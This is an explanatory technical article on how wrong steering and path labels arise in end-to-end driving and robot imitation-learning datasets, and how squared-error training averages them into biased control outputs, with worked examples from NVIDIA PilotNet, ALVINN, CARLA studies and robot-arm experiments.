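# Wrong training labels in neural networks that drive cars and steer robots

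## What is a label in a network that learns to steer from camera images?

An end-to-end driving network maps camera images directly to a steering command, a speed or a path to follow. Engineers train it on recordings of driving that pair each image with the command the driver gave at that moment or the path the car then took. That command or path is the image's training label, and training adjusts the network until its outputs come close to the labels.

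Other self-driving designs divide the work into modules, for instance one that finds lane markings and another that plans a path, and engineers can check what passes between them. An end-to-end network has no such intermediate outputs to check, so it depends heavily on its labels. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a network at the chip maker NVIDIA with the human driver's steering as its only training signal. That signal was enough for the first layers to learn to respond to the outlines of roads, although nobody had marked road edges for the network. It was also the network's only source of information on where to steer.

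### Behaviour cloning and the squared error

Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a control network on an expert's recorded actions. The expert is usually a human driver, but in a simulator it can be an autopilot program that reads the position of every object directly from the simulator.

Take one image, of a road that bends to the right, and suppose that the driver followed the bend along a circle with a radius of 50 metres. One way to write the steering command is as one divided by that radius, so the label is 0.02. A half-trained network outputs 0.005 for the same image. The error is 0.015 and its square is 0.000225. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how much each weight in a network contributed to an error, then shifts the weights a little so that the output for this image moves towards 0.02. Training repeats this over all the images and lowers the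 mean squared error:

L = (1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of images, xᵢ is an image, f(xᵢ) is the network's output for it and yᵢ is its label. Because the error is squared, an error to the left counts as much as an equal error to the right, and an error twice as large counts four times as much. The formula has no term for the road, so if the file holds 0.03 for the bend instead of the correct 0.02, training pulls the output towards 0.03.

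### NVIDIA's label pipeline of 2016

In NVIDIA's system, first called DAVE-2 and later PilotNet, such numbers came from the driver's steering. Three cameras behind the windscreen recorded time-stamped video while the equipment logged the driver's steering angle from the car's Controller Area Network (CAN) bus, the internal network that a car's electronic parts use to exchange messages.

Time stamps link each camera frame to its steering command. In the early trials described in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020), the cameras and the phone that stamped the CAN data ran on separate clocks. The team put the phone's clock display in front of the cameras at the start of each run and found that the clocks then stayed in sync for the hour or so that the run lasted.

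NVIDIA stored the curvature of the car's path, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, rather than the steering angle. The same steering angle sends cars of different build along different circles, and NVIDIA was collecting data with both a Lincoln MKZ and a Ford Focus. Curvature describes the circle itself, so it does not depend on the car's geometry. Neither does the radius, but it becomes infinite when the car drives straight. In NVIDIA's convention left turns are negative and right turns positive. As a road changes from a slight left bend to a slight right one, 1/r therefore passes smoothly from, say, −0.001 through zero to 0.001, while r goes to negative infinity and returns from positive infinity.

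By late March 2016 the team had collected about 72 hours of driving data. To train a network only to follow its lane, the team kept the stretches in which the driver stayed in lane and sampled them at ten frames a second. It also raised the share of frames from curves, because otherwise the network would have been biased towards driving straight.

Recordings of human driving were not enough on their own, because competent drivers rarely drift to the edge of the lane or point the car across it. The recordings therefore held few images from which a network could learn to recover, so NVIDIA made more. The left and right cameras supplied two off-centre views, since the left camera's picture resembles what the centre camera would have recorded if the car had been further to the left. Software produced the shifts in between, and all the rotations, by warping the picture from the nearest camera.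 It chose the size of each shift or rotation at random from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and twice the standard deviation that the team had measured in human drivers.

A shifted image needs a new label because the driver's steering command was right only for the car's actual position. NVIDIA's software calculated a command that would return the car to the intended position and direction within two seconds. These recovery labels were calculated by a rule, not recorded from a driver, so their accuracy depends on the rule and the measurements that go into it.

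A rough calculation shows how much the label depends on the car's speed. It is simpler than NVIDIA's rule because it ignores the direction in which the car ends up. A car that travels d metres along a circle of radius r moves sideways by about d²/2r. To move back half a metre in two seconds at 20 metres per second, it needs a curvature (1/r) of about 0.0006 per metre. At 10 metres per second it needs 0.0025, four times as much, for the same camera image. An error in the speed or the size of the shift would therefore make the label wrong.

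The recovery labels still seem to have been necessary. Before NVIDIA had a car that a computer could steer, the group tried its network on a Husky, a small wheeled robot, on an off-road path. When shifted images were the only recovery examples, the robot drove a few tens of metres and then drifted off. The team suspected that the network could not correct a wrong heading, so it added rotated images with matching steering corrections. The Husky then kept to the path. Bojarski and colleagues describe this informally and don't say how many runs they made, but adding the rotated images was the only change.

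### Offline and closed-loop tests

An offline test compares the network's outputs with recorded labels while the network controls nothing. A closed-loop test lets the network drive, in simulation or on a vehicle, so that its outputs change what it sees next. (Papers often call the offline test "open-loop".)

Offline test results and driving performance can disagree because every image in an offline test shows a place the expert drove to. Once the network steers, a small error moves the car, the next image comes from a slightly different spot, and errors can compound. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a small network in the driving simulator CARLA and measured an average steering error of about 0.013 on a scale from −1 to 1. Kieto points out that this figure covers only situations the expert encountered and does not show that the network can drive.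 At 20 decisions a second, one minute of driving gives an error 1,200 chances to affect what comes next.

Other traffic adds a further difference, because recorded cars do not react to the model during an offline replay. NVIDIA's developer post on its 2026 driving model, Alpamayo 2 Super, gives the example of a model that changes lanes while the car in the next lane continues along its recorded path. In offline tests, the closest of the model's six predicted paths lay on average 0.911 metres from the recorded one, almost the same as the preceding model's 0.916 metres. In closed-loop simulation, the newer model scored 1.50 and the older one 1.37. This gain is proportionally larger than the offline one, but it is uncertain because the error margins of the two scores overlap.

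For DAVE-2 the closed-loop test came first in a simulator built from recorded video. The simulator took the network's steering command, worked out where the car would have gone, and warped the next frame to match. Whenever the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted a human intervention and put the car back. NVIDIA charged six seconds for each intervention and reported the remaining time as a percentage:

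autonomy = (1 − 6 × interventions / seconds driven) × 100

Ten interventions in 600 seconds thus give a score of 90%. On real roads, the system steered for about 98% of a typical drive in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns from one road onto another. It also drove ten miles on a divided highway without an intervention.

Because human drivers do not always keep to the middle of the lane, the team marked the lane centre by hand in each frame of the test video. The simulator measured the car's departures from that centre, which was a different standard from the one in the training data. An offline test normally has no such outside reference, so a network that reproduces a fault present in both the training and test labels will score well.

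### From a steering angle to a path

The first labels of this kind were calculated. Pomerleau (1988), in *ALVINN*, trained a road-following network for a test vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University on simulated road images. The label was the curvature that would bring the vehicle to the road centre seven metres ahead, encoded as values across 45 output units that were highest at the correct turn and fell off on either side. By 1990 the project was using labels from a human driver. Pomerleau (1990), in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, described training a network in under five minutes from the driver's responses. DAVE, a radio-controlled model car that a US defence research agency funded from 2003, also learned from images and a human operator's steering, but it crashed about every 20 metres in cluttered surroundings.

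DAVE-2 still used a single steering value as its label, but NVIDIA later dropped this approach. A steering angle alone does not determine a real car's path, which also depends on the car's dynamics, the road surface and its sideways slope, and it gives no information about where the car is heading next. By 2020, PilotNet's label was a path of 100 three-dimensional points, one metre apart, which a separate controller then followed. The points first came from the human driver's path and later from the lane centre.

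The label is now usually a path. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues used the car's recorded positions over the next three seconds, 15 points in all, with training sets of up to 8,192 hours. NVIDIA's report *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) returns to curvature because training on raw positions proved sensitive to sensor noise. NVIDIA converts the recorded path into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one for each tenth of a second, with a fitting method that smooths out rapid fluctuations. The model also trains on written explanations of the driving decisions. The current model, Alpamayo 2 Super, uses the same 64-pair format. It was trained on roughly 115,000 hours of video and 3.7 million written explanations, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026). NVIDIA offers it as a teacher for smaller networks that run in the car, so its outputs can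 become labels for those networks.

Some systems from 2026 don't use human drivers' paths as labels. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) first trained a teacher by trial and error in simulated traffic built from real driving logs, then trained a camera-only network on the paths the teacher drove. These labels avoid human drivers' lapses, but they reproduce any bad habits the teacher has.

### What counts as a wrong label

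Label corruption is any difference between the label in the data and the correct label, whatever its cause. If a car follows a right-hand bend with a radius of 100 metres and the file holds 0 instead of 0.010, that label is corrupt. A label of 0.010 that belongs to a different frame is also corrupt, because the image has the wrong command even if the camera and the steering sensor both worked perfectly.

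Random label noise consists of errors that average to zero for any given kind of image. For example, a jittery steering sensor might record four passes through the same bend as 0.008, 0.009, 0.011 and 0.012. Each label is wrong, but their mean is the correct value, 0.010.

Systematic label error shifts the labels for a given kind of image in the same direction. A steering sensor whose zero point is off by 0.001 records every 0.010 as 0.011, and a straight road as a gentle right turn with a radius of one kilometre. More recordings from the same car will not average this error out.

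Both definitions include the words "for a given kind of image" because an average over the whole dataset cannot distinguish random noise from systematic error. Suppose someone reverses the sign of every steering label in a dataset with as many left bends as right ones. The errors are all positive on left bends and all negative on right bends, and they sum to zero over the whole dataset. Yet every label on a bend is wrong, and wrong in the same direction for bends of the same kind. Similarly, labels that lag behind the images are too small at the start of a right-hand bend and too large at its end. If e is the stored label minus the correct one and x is the image, the average of e given x is zero for random noise and nonzero for systematic error.

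Whether a label is correct depends on what the network is for. NVIDIA's data-collection drivers typically deviated from the lane centre with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. A perfect recording of their steering is correct if the aim is to imitate them, but slightly wrong if the aim is to hold the middle of the lane. A stored label can also differ from the raw record on purpose. Kieto collected some demonstrations by keyboard, where a steering key is either up or down, and smoothed the signal before storing it. At each step of 0.05 seconds, the filtered steering moved a fifth of the way towards the key's value.

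A distorted image is a separate fault from a wrong label. NVIDIA's warping software treated everything below the horizon as lying on flat ground, which distorted poles, trees and other cars. The recovery label can be exactly right for the shift even though no camera would record that image. In 2016 the group thought these distortions were harmless, but it later had to revise that view.

Missing data is a separate fault, because every label in a dataset can be right while whole situations are absent or rare. The Husky drifted off its path because its training data lacked rotated images. In Kieto's training set, 89% of the short sequences showed straight driving, and about 5% each showed left and right turns. Late in training, the squared error on left turns was about 2.6 times that on straight stretches, which Kieto links to the small number of turns. NVIDIA's recovery images filled a gap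 in the data with distorted pictures and calculated labels, so if a car trained on them recovers badly, any of the three faults could be the cause.

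## How do wrong labels get into driving data, and how common are they?

Some label errors arise while the car is recording. Others arise later, when engineers make extra images from the recordings or tag them by manoeuvre.

### Camera and steering logs out of step

A car's camera and steering sensor run at different rates, often on separate clocks, so software has to match a steering value to each frame. In *End-to-End Deep Learning for Steering Autonomous Vehicles Considering Temporal Dependencies* (2017), steering readings arrive over the CAN bus about 100 times a second, far more often than camera frames. The software smooths out sensor noise and then takes one value per frame. *Learning a Driving Simulator* (2016), which used the test car of the driver-assistance company comma.ai, stored time stamps for both streams and estimated the steering at each frame by linear interpolation.

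Alignment is cruder when the car's data has no precise time stamps of its own. *DDD20 End-to-End Event Camera Driving Dataset* (2020) stamped both the camera and car data with the recording computer's clock. The car supplied only about ten readings a second, so a frame could fall up to 50 milliseconds from the nearest one. *Augmenting End-to-End Steering Angle Prediction with CAN Bus Data* (2023) had a log and video that were completely out of sync, and realigned them by matching frames in which the car visibly stood still to log entries with a speed of zero. A stop can last many seconds, so this match is only as exact as someone's judgement of when the car stopped or moved off.

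*End-to-End Learning of Driving Models with Surround-View Cameras and Route Planners* (2018) uses 60 hours of Swiss driving and reports a timing error of up to 10 milliseconds between the CAN data and the video. The paper calls this tolerable because drivers change their commands fairly slowly, and a rough calculation supports this. If a car enters a bend and the curvature of its path rises steadily from 0 to 0.01 over two seconds, a label that lags by 10 milliseconds is too small by 0.00005, or 0.5% of the final value. A lag of 200 milliseconds makes it too small by 0.001, or 10%. The error disappears in the part of the bend where the curvature is constant.

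A label that matches the exact moment of the image can also be wrong, because the car needs time to act on a command. In *Combating the effects of speed and delays in end-to-end self-driving*, Tampuu, Uduste and Roosild (2023) deliberately shifted the steering labels for a one-tenth-scale model car in steps of 50 milliseconds. A network trained on later commands predicts the command the car will need once its small onboard computer has finished calculating.

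The correct label also depends on speed, because a driver has to start turning before the bend, at a distance equal to the delay multiplied by the speed. With a total delay of 0.3 seconds, that distance is 6 metres at 20 metres per second and 3 metres at 10. An image taken between those two points should be labelled as a turn at the higher speed and as straight driving at the lower one, so labels recorded at one speed are partly wrong for a car that drives at another. Tampuu and colleagues encountered this mismatch in earlier work, when they tested a full-sized car on narrow rural roads at 0.5 to 0.8 times the speed of the human driver in the recordings.

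### Steering zero and scale

A wrong zero point adds the same amount to every label, while a scale error multiplies every label by the same factor, so the scale error has no effect on straight roads and the most effect in sharp bends. If the scale is 10% too high, a label of 0.002 becomes 0.0022 and a label of 0.02 becomes 0.022.

Steering labels can have the wrong scale or sign even when the sensor works, because datasets store steering in different ways. The recordings in *Incorporating Orientations into End-to-end Driving Model for Steering Control* (2021) store the angle in radians multiplied by 1,000, with negative numbers for left. *DDD20* gives the angle of the steering wheel in degrees, up to 720 in either direction. A program that merges the two has to convert the units, and if it mistakes degrees for radians, the labels come out about 57 times too large. An error that large is easy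 to spot, but a slightly wrong steering ratio (the number of degrees the steering wheel turns for each degree at the front wheels) is harder to notice. If the true ratio is 15 and the software assumes 16, every front-wheel angle comes out about 6% too small.

The zero point can also differ from one machine or recording session to the next. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) describes this problem in robot arms from the Chinese company AgiBot, where the same recorded joint value can correspond to different physical positions. In the team's experiment, the robot succeeded in only 20% of trials with offset data, against 63.3% with clean data, even though the positive and negative offsets cancelled out. Those offsets were in the joint readings that the network receives as input, so the result applies to steering labels only by analogy.

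### The driver's own mistakes

A label can match the driver's action and still be wrong because the driver steered badly. Tampuu and colleagues used a gamepad whose stick makes intermediate commands difficult, so most of the recorded labels were full left, full right or straight ahead. An experienced operator could use a wider range of steering commands at low speed, but rushed to the extremes at high speed. For their study of speed, the researchers therefore trained a first network to drive and recorded its steering instead.

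The model car's software also lets the operator delete the last few seconds of a recording, five by default, after a mistake such as driving into a wall. If the mistake began before that, the earlier commands stay in the data unless someone finds them when watching the recording.

Mistakes are harder to notice when the task succeeds. An operator steering a robot arm over a delayed video link sees an overshoot only after it has happened, then pauses and corrects it. The Maniformer team collected demonstrations with such pauses and detours, in which the wrist travelled 33% further on average than in clean ones. Every demonstration still moved a block to its destination, so a check of the outcome alone would have accepted them all. A network trained on a mixture of the two kinds reproduced about 90% of the extra distance.

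### Mirrored and shifted images

Engineers can double a dataset by mirroring each image, but they then have to reverse the sign of the steering label. A right-hand bend with a label of 0.02 becomes a left-hand bend, and its correct label is −0.02. If the program copies the old label, the error is 0.04, twice the size of the correct command. The error is zero on a straight road, so the average error can look small in a dataset of mostly straight driving. For other kinds of label, the program has to reverse the sideways coordinate of every point on a path, and swap "change to the left lane" with "change to the right lane".

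For shifted images, the rough formula from the previous section makes the recovery label proportional to the shift and inversely proportional to the square of the speed. If a camera sits 55 centimetres from the centre line but the settings list it at 50, the labels are 9% too small. If the recorded speed is 10% too high, they are about 17% too small. In both cases, the errors for left and right shifts have opposite signs, and the labels bring the car back too gently from either side.

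The driver's position in the lane can also make a label wrong. Suppose the network should learn to hold the lane centre, but the rule for labelling shifted images steers the car back to the driver's own path. If the driver was 20 centimetres left of centre and software shifts the view another 50 centimetres left, the image shows a car 70 centimetres off centre, but the label corrects for only 50.

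The errors from drivers' drift don't average out, even though drivers drift both ways, because among pictures taken far to the left, the driver was more often left of centre than right. NVIDIA's random shifts had twice the standard deviation of the drivers' own drift. If both follow a normal distribution and are independent, the driver's drift accounts on average for a fifth of the distance from the centre. The recovery labels would then be about 20% too weak to return the car to the middle of the lane as intended. This figure is a calculation, and NVIDIA did not report measuring it.

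### Manoeuvre tags

The same view of the road can precede staying in lane, changing lanes or taking an exit, so the recorded path alone isn't enough to train a network to do all three. A person or a program also has to tag which manoeuvre the driver was making. By 2020, NVIDIA's PilotNet had seven outputs, including one for staying in lane and one for each half of a lane change. People watched the recordings and cut them into clips by manoeuvre, and some of these tags were used as inputs during training to specify which behaviour the network should produce.

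If a labeller tags a lane change as lane keeping, the lane-keeping output is trained to leave its lane, even if the path is accurate to the centimetre. This kind of mix-up occurred in NVIDIA's simulation tests, where sequences with lane changes were mistakenly included in a test of networks that could only keep their lane. Bojarski and colleagues also found that a few mislabelled critical segments could cause unexpected failures. The labellers who tagged the clips also marked the lane edges, and the target path ran midway between them, so placing one edge 20 centimetres too far out would move the path by 10 centimetres.

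Similarly, some demonstrations in robot datasets carry the wrong written instruction. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports that a real robot's average success rate rose from 73.8% to 90.0% after the researchers' method replaced the instructions it had flagged as wrong.

### Automatic labels

Tagging thousands of hours of driving by hand is expensive, so Naumann and colleagues used a program. Their network receives the type of manoeuvre, the distance to it and, for a turn, the angle. The program compared the car's recorded path with possible routes along the map's lanes and chose the best match. It tagged a turn where the lane had several onward branches and a lane change where the car crossed into a neighbouring lane. When successive snapshots of the map gave different results for the same action, the program used the majority result.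 The final dataset was 91.8% lane keeping, 5.2% turns and 3% lane changes.

The paper's appendix reports a check on the turn angles. The map divides each lane into segments called lanelets. The team calculated one angle from a straight line fitted locally to the lanelet and another from a line fitted to the whole lanelet, and counted the label as accurate if the two matched. Accuracy dropped in sharper turns. The appendix plots the share of accurate labels for each range of angles, but its text doesn't give the percentages.

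Such a drop is plausible because a gentle bend hardly changes direction along its length, so the two lines nearly agree. In a right-angle turn, a line through one part of the lane can point in a quite different direction from a line through the whole lane. Naumann and colleagues describe the mismatches as rare and link many of them to complex or unusual road layouts. They inspected these cases by hand and judged that the mismatches did not significantly degrade the tags.

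That judgement may be sound for a study of how performance grows with the amount of data, but the check is limited as evidence of label quality. Both angles come from the same map, so a mistake in the map would affect both and could go unnoticed. The check also covers only a tag that the network receives as input, not the 15-point path that it learns to reproduce. The least accurate tags are those for sharp turns, and all turns make up only 5.2% of the data, so errors in those tags would barely change an average over the whole dataset.

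Automatic labelling can also copy one mistake many times. The method in *RoboAtom* (2026) transfers the stage labels from an annotated robot recording to other recordings of the same task. If the annotated recording has a wrong skill name or a misplaced boundary, the other recordings get the same error. This makes the errors systematic, while a tired human labeller would probably make more varied mistakes.

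### Deliberate poisoning

Poisoning means altering training data on purpose. Changed steering labels could bias a network's steering to one side, either everywhere or only in one kind of scene. A bias limited to one kind of scene would be harder to notice, because the network would drive normally elsewhere and only a very small share of the dataset's labels might be wrong.

Tests with random errors are a poor guide to the harm an attacker could do. *PAVE* (2026) flipped some of the labels that a second network had assigned to a robot's practice attempts. The score on a simulated benchmark fell from 87.0 to 83.8 with 10% of the labels flipped and to 82.7 with 20% flipped. The paper warns that systematic errors in rare recovery situations are a different risk, and an attacker could choose to introduce those errors.

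### Correct labels that the camera cannot explain

Some labels are accurate and come from good driving, yet a network cannot learn them because the image does not show what the expert reacted to. Suppose an expert brakes for a pedestrian behind a parked van. The camera records only the van and a clear road, and the label is to brake. Another recording of the same street has no pedestrian, so a nearly identical image is labeled to continue. Both commands are right, so neither label is corrupt in the sense defined earlier, but no rule based on the image alone can reproduce both.

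Simulated experts are especially prone to producing wrong labels because they know where every object is. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) identified three mismatches between PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert for the CARLA simulator, and the network that learns from it. The expert reacts to road users that the network's sensors cannot detect. It also knows every road user's exact speed, so it can drive safely with margins that would be dangerous for a network that has to estimate speeds. And it follows a detailed route, while the network receives a single target point ahead.

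The team dealt with the first two by changing the expert. The new version ignores road users outside the camera's view and allows for weather and time of day when it checks which ones are visible. It brakes near visible hazards even when it predicts no collision, drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming cars when it turns across traffic. Because the network's inputs may not show the speed limit, the expert now keeps to the posted limit or the typical speed of nearby traffic, whichever is lower.

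The researchers then trained the same network on equal amounts of data from the old and new experts. They scored its driving as the share of the route it completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with each infraction. The table gives average scores out of 100 over three training runs.

| Benchmark | Routes | Old expert's data | New expert's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest6 v2 | 36, about 2 km each | 22.51 ± 4.42 | 34.05 ± 1.50 |
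| Bench2Drive | 220, about 150 m each | 83.56 ± 0.32 | 84.94 ± 0.50 |

The two experts scored 73 each on the long routes, and 97.0 and 96.8 on the short ones, so the gain does not come from a better driver. It is less clear how much of it comes from removing labels with hidden causes. The new expert is also more cautious, which may leave an imperfect imitator more room for error, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

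To address the third mismatch, Nguyen and colleagues changed the network instead of the expert. Removing a late processing stage that gave the target point too much influence raised the long-route score to 40.70. Replacing the single target point with three, for the previous, current and next targets, raised it to 42.13, a gain within the spread between training runs. On the short routes, the same change raised the score from 87.26 to 89.29, well outside that spread. Labels that had been ambiguous became easier to learn once the network had more information about the route.

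All of this concerns a programmed expert in a simulator, and the paper leaves open whether the same remedy would help with human drivers. The Maniformer team found a similar problem with human operators and a real robot. They placed a block outside the robot camera's initial view, and the robot had to pick it up with the nearer hand. When the operators could see the block directly, the trained network chose the correct arm in 50% of 30 trials, no better than chance. When operators were limited to the robot's view but already knew where the block was, the figure was 53%. It rose to 100% when the operator first made the robot lean over and look. A driver who glances in a mirror, or remembers a junction from the day before, may create the same kind of wrong label for a network with only a forward camera.

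### How often labels are wrong

Nobody seems to have published a measured rate of wrong steering or path labels in 2025 or 2026, although such a count may exist. Naumann and colleagues mention only "a small proportion of noisy samples" among their automatic tags. The nearest figure from robot data comes from *Physical Words* (2026), in which a GPT model divided demonstrations into stages and named the action in each. The researchers labelled 500 random examples by hand and agreed with the model on 95% of them. Given the sample size, the true error rate is probably between 3% and 7%. The model's typical mistakes involved incidental movements, such as labelling a finger tap on the table during a pause as "click". These labels name actions and contain no motor commands, so their error rate can't be used to estimate how often steering labels are wrong.

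The best-known count of wrong labels in driving data comes from Roboflow (2020), a company that makes computer-vision tools. It checked the object labels by hand in 15,000 images from a dataset by the online school Udacity and found problems in 4,986 images (33%). Thousands of vehicles and hundreds of pedestrians had no box around them, and some boxes were duplicated, far too large or drawn around nothing. The dataset also had 217 images with no labels at all, although they showed cars, people or other objects that should have been labeled.

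The count included any image with even one missing box, so the share of labels that were wrong could be far below a third. If each image held ten objects and errors occurred independently, an error rate of about 4% per object would put at least one error in a third of the images. The count did not cover steering values, so it gives no estimate of how many of those are wrong.

Steering labels can be wrong even though they come from a sensor. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), engineers at the car-parts maker Bosch, stress that label quality matters whether the source is a person, a sensor or an algorithm. But an error rate is harder to define for steering than for boxes. A pedestrian either has a box or does not, whereas nearly every steering value differs a little from the ideal one, so someone has to decide how large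 a difference counts as wrong. For example, if the zero point is off by 0.001 and the recordings are otherwise perfect, all the labels are wrong with a tolerance of 0.0005, and none are with a tolerance of 0.002.

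## What does the network learn from wrong labels?

When similar scenes have different steering labels, a network trained with squared error outputs roughly the average of those labels. Most effects of wrong labels on such a network follow from this averaging, and the size of each can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### Why squared error leads to the average label

Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018), in *Noise2Noise*, a paper on restoring damaged images, begin with several unreliable readings of a room's temperature. The single number with the smallest average squared distance from the readings is their mean. The same holds for steering labels. Take all the images that show one kind of bend, let y stand for their labels and m for the mean of those labels, and suppose the network gives the same output z for all of them. Then

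average of (z − y)² = (z − m)² + variance of the labels

The variance does not depend on z, so training can lower the error only by moving z towards m. The error over the whole dataset is a weighted sum of these errors, one for each kind of image, so a network flexible enough to treat each kind separately minimizes it by outputting the mean label for each.

Now suppose that a share p of the labels for one kind of image is wrong. Let g(x) be the right command for image x and h(x) the average of the wrong labels on images like it. With ample data, the network learns

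f(x) = (1 − p) g(x) + p h(x)

The correct label for the 50-metre bend is 0.02. If 10% of the labels have the wrong sign, the network learns the average, 0.9 × 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.016, which is the curvature of a circle with a radius of 62.5 metres. It therefore turns too gently every time, rather than turning the wrong way one time in ten.

*Task Agnostic Robust Learning on Corrupt Outputs by Correlation-Guided Mixture Density Networks* (2018) describes wrong labels with the same mixture of a right and a wrong function. In one experiment, Choi, Hong and colleagues trained a network to fit a simple curve after replacing some of the target values with random numbers between −1 and 3, which average 1. The table checks the formula by comparing the error it predicts for their curve with the typical (root-mean-square) error they measured.

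| Share of targets replaced | Predicted error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.21 | 0.413 |
| 40% | 0.43 | 0.452 |
| 60% | 0.64 | 0.636 |
| 80% | 0.85 | 0.829 |

The formula fits well from 40% upwards, but at 20% the measured error is almost twice the prediction. The paper does not explain why. The network's curve may have bent towards individual wrong points, which the formula does not account for. Fitting a curve with one input number is also much simpler than processing a camera image, so the match is only modest evidence that the formula applies to driving.

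### What each kind of error does

The next table applies the formula to the 50-metre bend with 10% of the labels wrong. Here b is the size of an offset and ȳ is the mean label of the whole dataset.

| Fault in 10% of labels | Average wrong label | Learned command | Output (correct: 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise with mean zero | g | g | 0.02 |
| Offset b = 0.005 | g + b | g + pb | 0.0205 |
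| Reversed sign | −g | (1 − 2p)g | 0.016 |
| Labels shuffled at random | ȳ | (1 − p)g + pȳ | 0.018 if ȳ = 0 |
| Delay, at a point where the late label is 0.01 | earlier g | (1 − p)g + p × earlier g | 0.019 |

Random noise cancels out because its average is zero. When Lehtinen and colleagues trained image-restoration networks on noisy target pictures instead of clean ones, quality hardly changed, at 31.61 decibels with noisy targets and 31.63 with clean ones (higher is better). But the network needs more data when the labels are noisy. The variance of a mean is the variance of the noise divided by the number of labels, so if the labels for a bend scatter with a standard deviation of 0.004, the mean of 16 labels is typically off by 0.001 and the mean of 1,600 by 0.0001. These figures assume independent errors. A driver's wobble affects many consecutive frames in the same way, so 1,600 frames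 from one drive contain far fewer than 1,600 independent errors.

The noise also has to average zero in the unit that the dataset stores. *Nonlinear Noise2Noise for Efficient Monte Carlo Denoiser Training* (2025) states the condition that the expected value of the noisy target must equal the clean target. If a faulty measurement gives the radius of the 50-metre bend as 40 metres half the time and 60 metres the other half, the mean radius is right. But if the dataset stores curvature, the mean label is 0.0208 per metre, about 4% too high. Clipping causes a similar bias. If the steering scale ends at 1, noise at full lock can only lower the recorded value, so the network learns to steer slightly short of full lock.

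If a fraction p of the labels are offset by b, every output shifts by pb, including those for straight roads. Suppose one of four cars in a fleet records every curvature 0.001 too high and all four supply equal amounts of data. The network then steers 0.00025 too far to the right everywhere. But labels average out only across images that the network treats alike. If that car's bonnet is visible in its images, the network can distinguish them from the others and learn the full offset of 0.001 for that car and none for the rest.

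Reversed signs do twice as much harm as shuffled labels at the same rate if the mean label in the dataset is zero. When half the signs are reversed, the wrong labels cancel the correct ones and the network learns to drive straight ahead at every bend. When more than half are reversed, it learns to turn the wrong way. Shuffling never reverses a turn in a balanced dataset, but it pulls every output towards the dataset mean. If most of the recorded bends go left, the mean is slightly left, so the network learns to steer slightly left even on straight roads.

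If all labels lag by the same time, the network learns the command from that much earlier and starts and ends every bend late. This lag adds to the computer's processing time, as Tampuu and colleagues point out for labels recorded before the frame. If only some recordings lag, the network averages the on-time and late labels, which blurs the start of the bend. Suppose the correct label jumps from 0 to 0.02 at one point on a road, and 40% of the labels are half a second late. The learned command is then 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012 for the first half second of the bend and 0.02 after that. Lehtinen and colleagues describe the same effect in networks that sharpen pictures, which average all the plausible positions of an edge and produce a blurred one.

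### Why the overall error rate misleads

The p in the formula is the corruption rate for one kind of image, which can be very different from the rate in the whole dataset. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 frames, of which 2,000 show sharp bends, and 500 of those have labels with reversed signs. Only 0.5% of the dataset is wrong, but 25% of the sharp bends are. The learned command for sharp bends is (1 − 2 × 0.25)g, or half of what it should be. For the 50-metre bend, the network outputs 0.01, which is right for a radius of 100 metres.

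If the same 500 reversals were spread evenly across all 100,000 frames, the steering command at each bend would be only 1% weaker. But they might all come from a few passes through one junction, since 500 frames are just 50 seconds of driving at ten frames a second. The network could then learn to turn the wrong way at that junction but correctly everywhere else.

Sharp bends are rare in real recordings too. *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera* (2018) used recordings in which more than 90% of steering-wheel angles were within 10 degrees of straight ahead, or about half a degree at the front wheels. In the 100,000-frame example, a network that steers half as much as it should in every sharp bend but is otherwise perfect has an average error of only 0.0002 against correct labels.

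Rebalancing a dataset to give bends more weight, as NVIDIA did, changes the effect of wrong labels. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) sorted the data into eight bins by recorded steering angle and drew equally from each in every training step. In *CARIL*, Delavari, Khalil and Kwon (2025) capped the number of frames for each range of steering. Their two sets of 300,000 simulated images shrank to 38,380 and 43,904, even with mirrored copies added.

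Rebalancing sorts frames into bins by their recorded label, so a straight road wrongly labelled as a bend ends up among the bends. Suppose a dataset has 98,000 straight frames, 1,000 sharp right bends and 1,000 sharp left bends, and 100 of the straight frames wrongly carry the label 0.02. Without rebalancing, these errors move the output on straight roads by 0.00002. With equal sampling from three bins (left, straight and right), the right-hand bin holds 1,100 frames and the straight bin 97,900, so training uses each frame in the right-hand bin about 89 times as often. The wrong share among straight images rises from 0.1% to about 8%, and the learned command on a straight road becomes 0.0017, a steady right turn with a radius of about 600 metres. Rebalancing does not have this effect on the 500 reversed signs if left and right bends are equally common and equally affected, because the reversed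 frames then swap bins.

### Mirrored images and a small car from 2020

Mirroring can cancel a constant offset in the labels. Suppose every label is too large by b. A right-hand bend whose correct label is g then has the label g + b, and a left-hand bend of the same shape has −g + b. After mirroring, the left-hand bend looks like a right-hand one, and its label changes sign to become g − b. With equal numbers of both, the labels average to g.

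The offset does not cancel fully if turns in one direction are more common. The track that Tampuu and colleagues used had five left turns and one right turn. If each turn supplies the same number of frames, then for every real right-turn image with an error of +b there are five mirrored ones with an error of −b. The network's error is then −2b/3 in right turns and +2b/3 in left turns. An offset to the right therefore makes the network steer too weakly in both directions, but it still cancels on straight stretches.

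For mirroring to work, the network must also treat real and mirrored images alike. If it can tell them apart because oncoming traffic is on the wrong side of the road in the mirrored ones, it can learn an error of +b for real images and −b for mirrored ones. It only sees real images on the road, so the error of +b remains. Mirroring does not correct reversed signs, a wrong scale or a delay, because the mirrored copy has the same fault.

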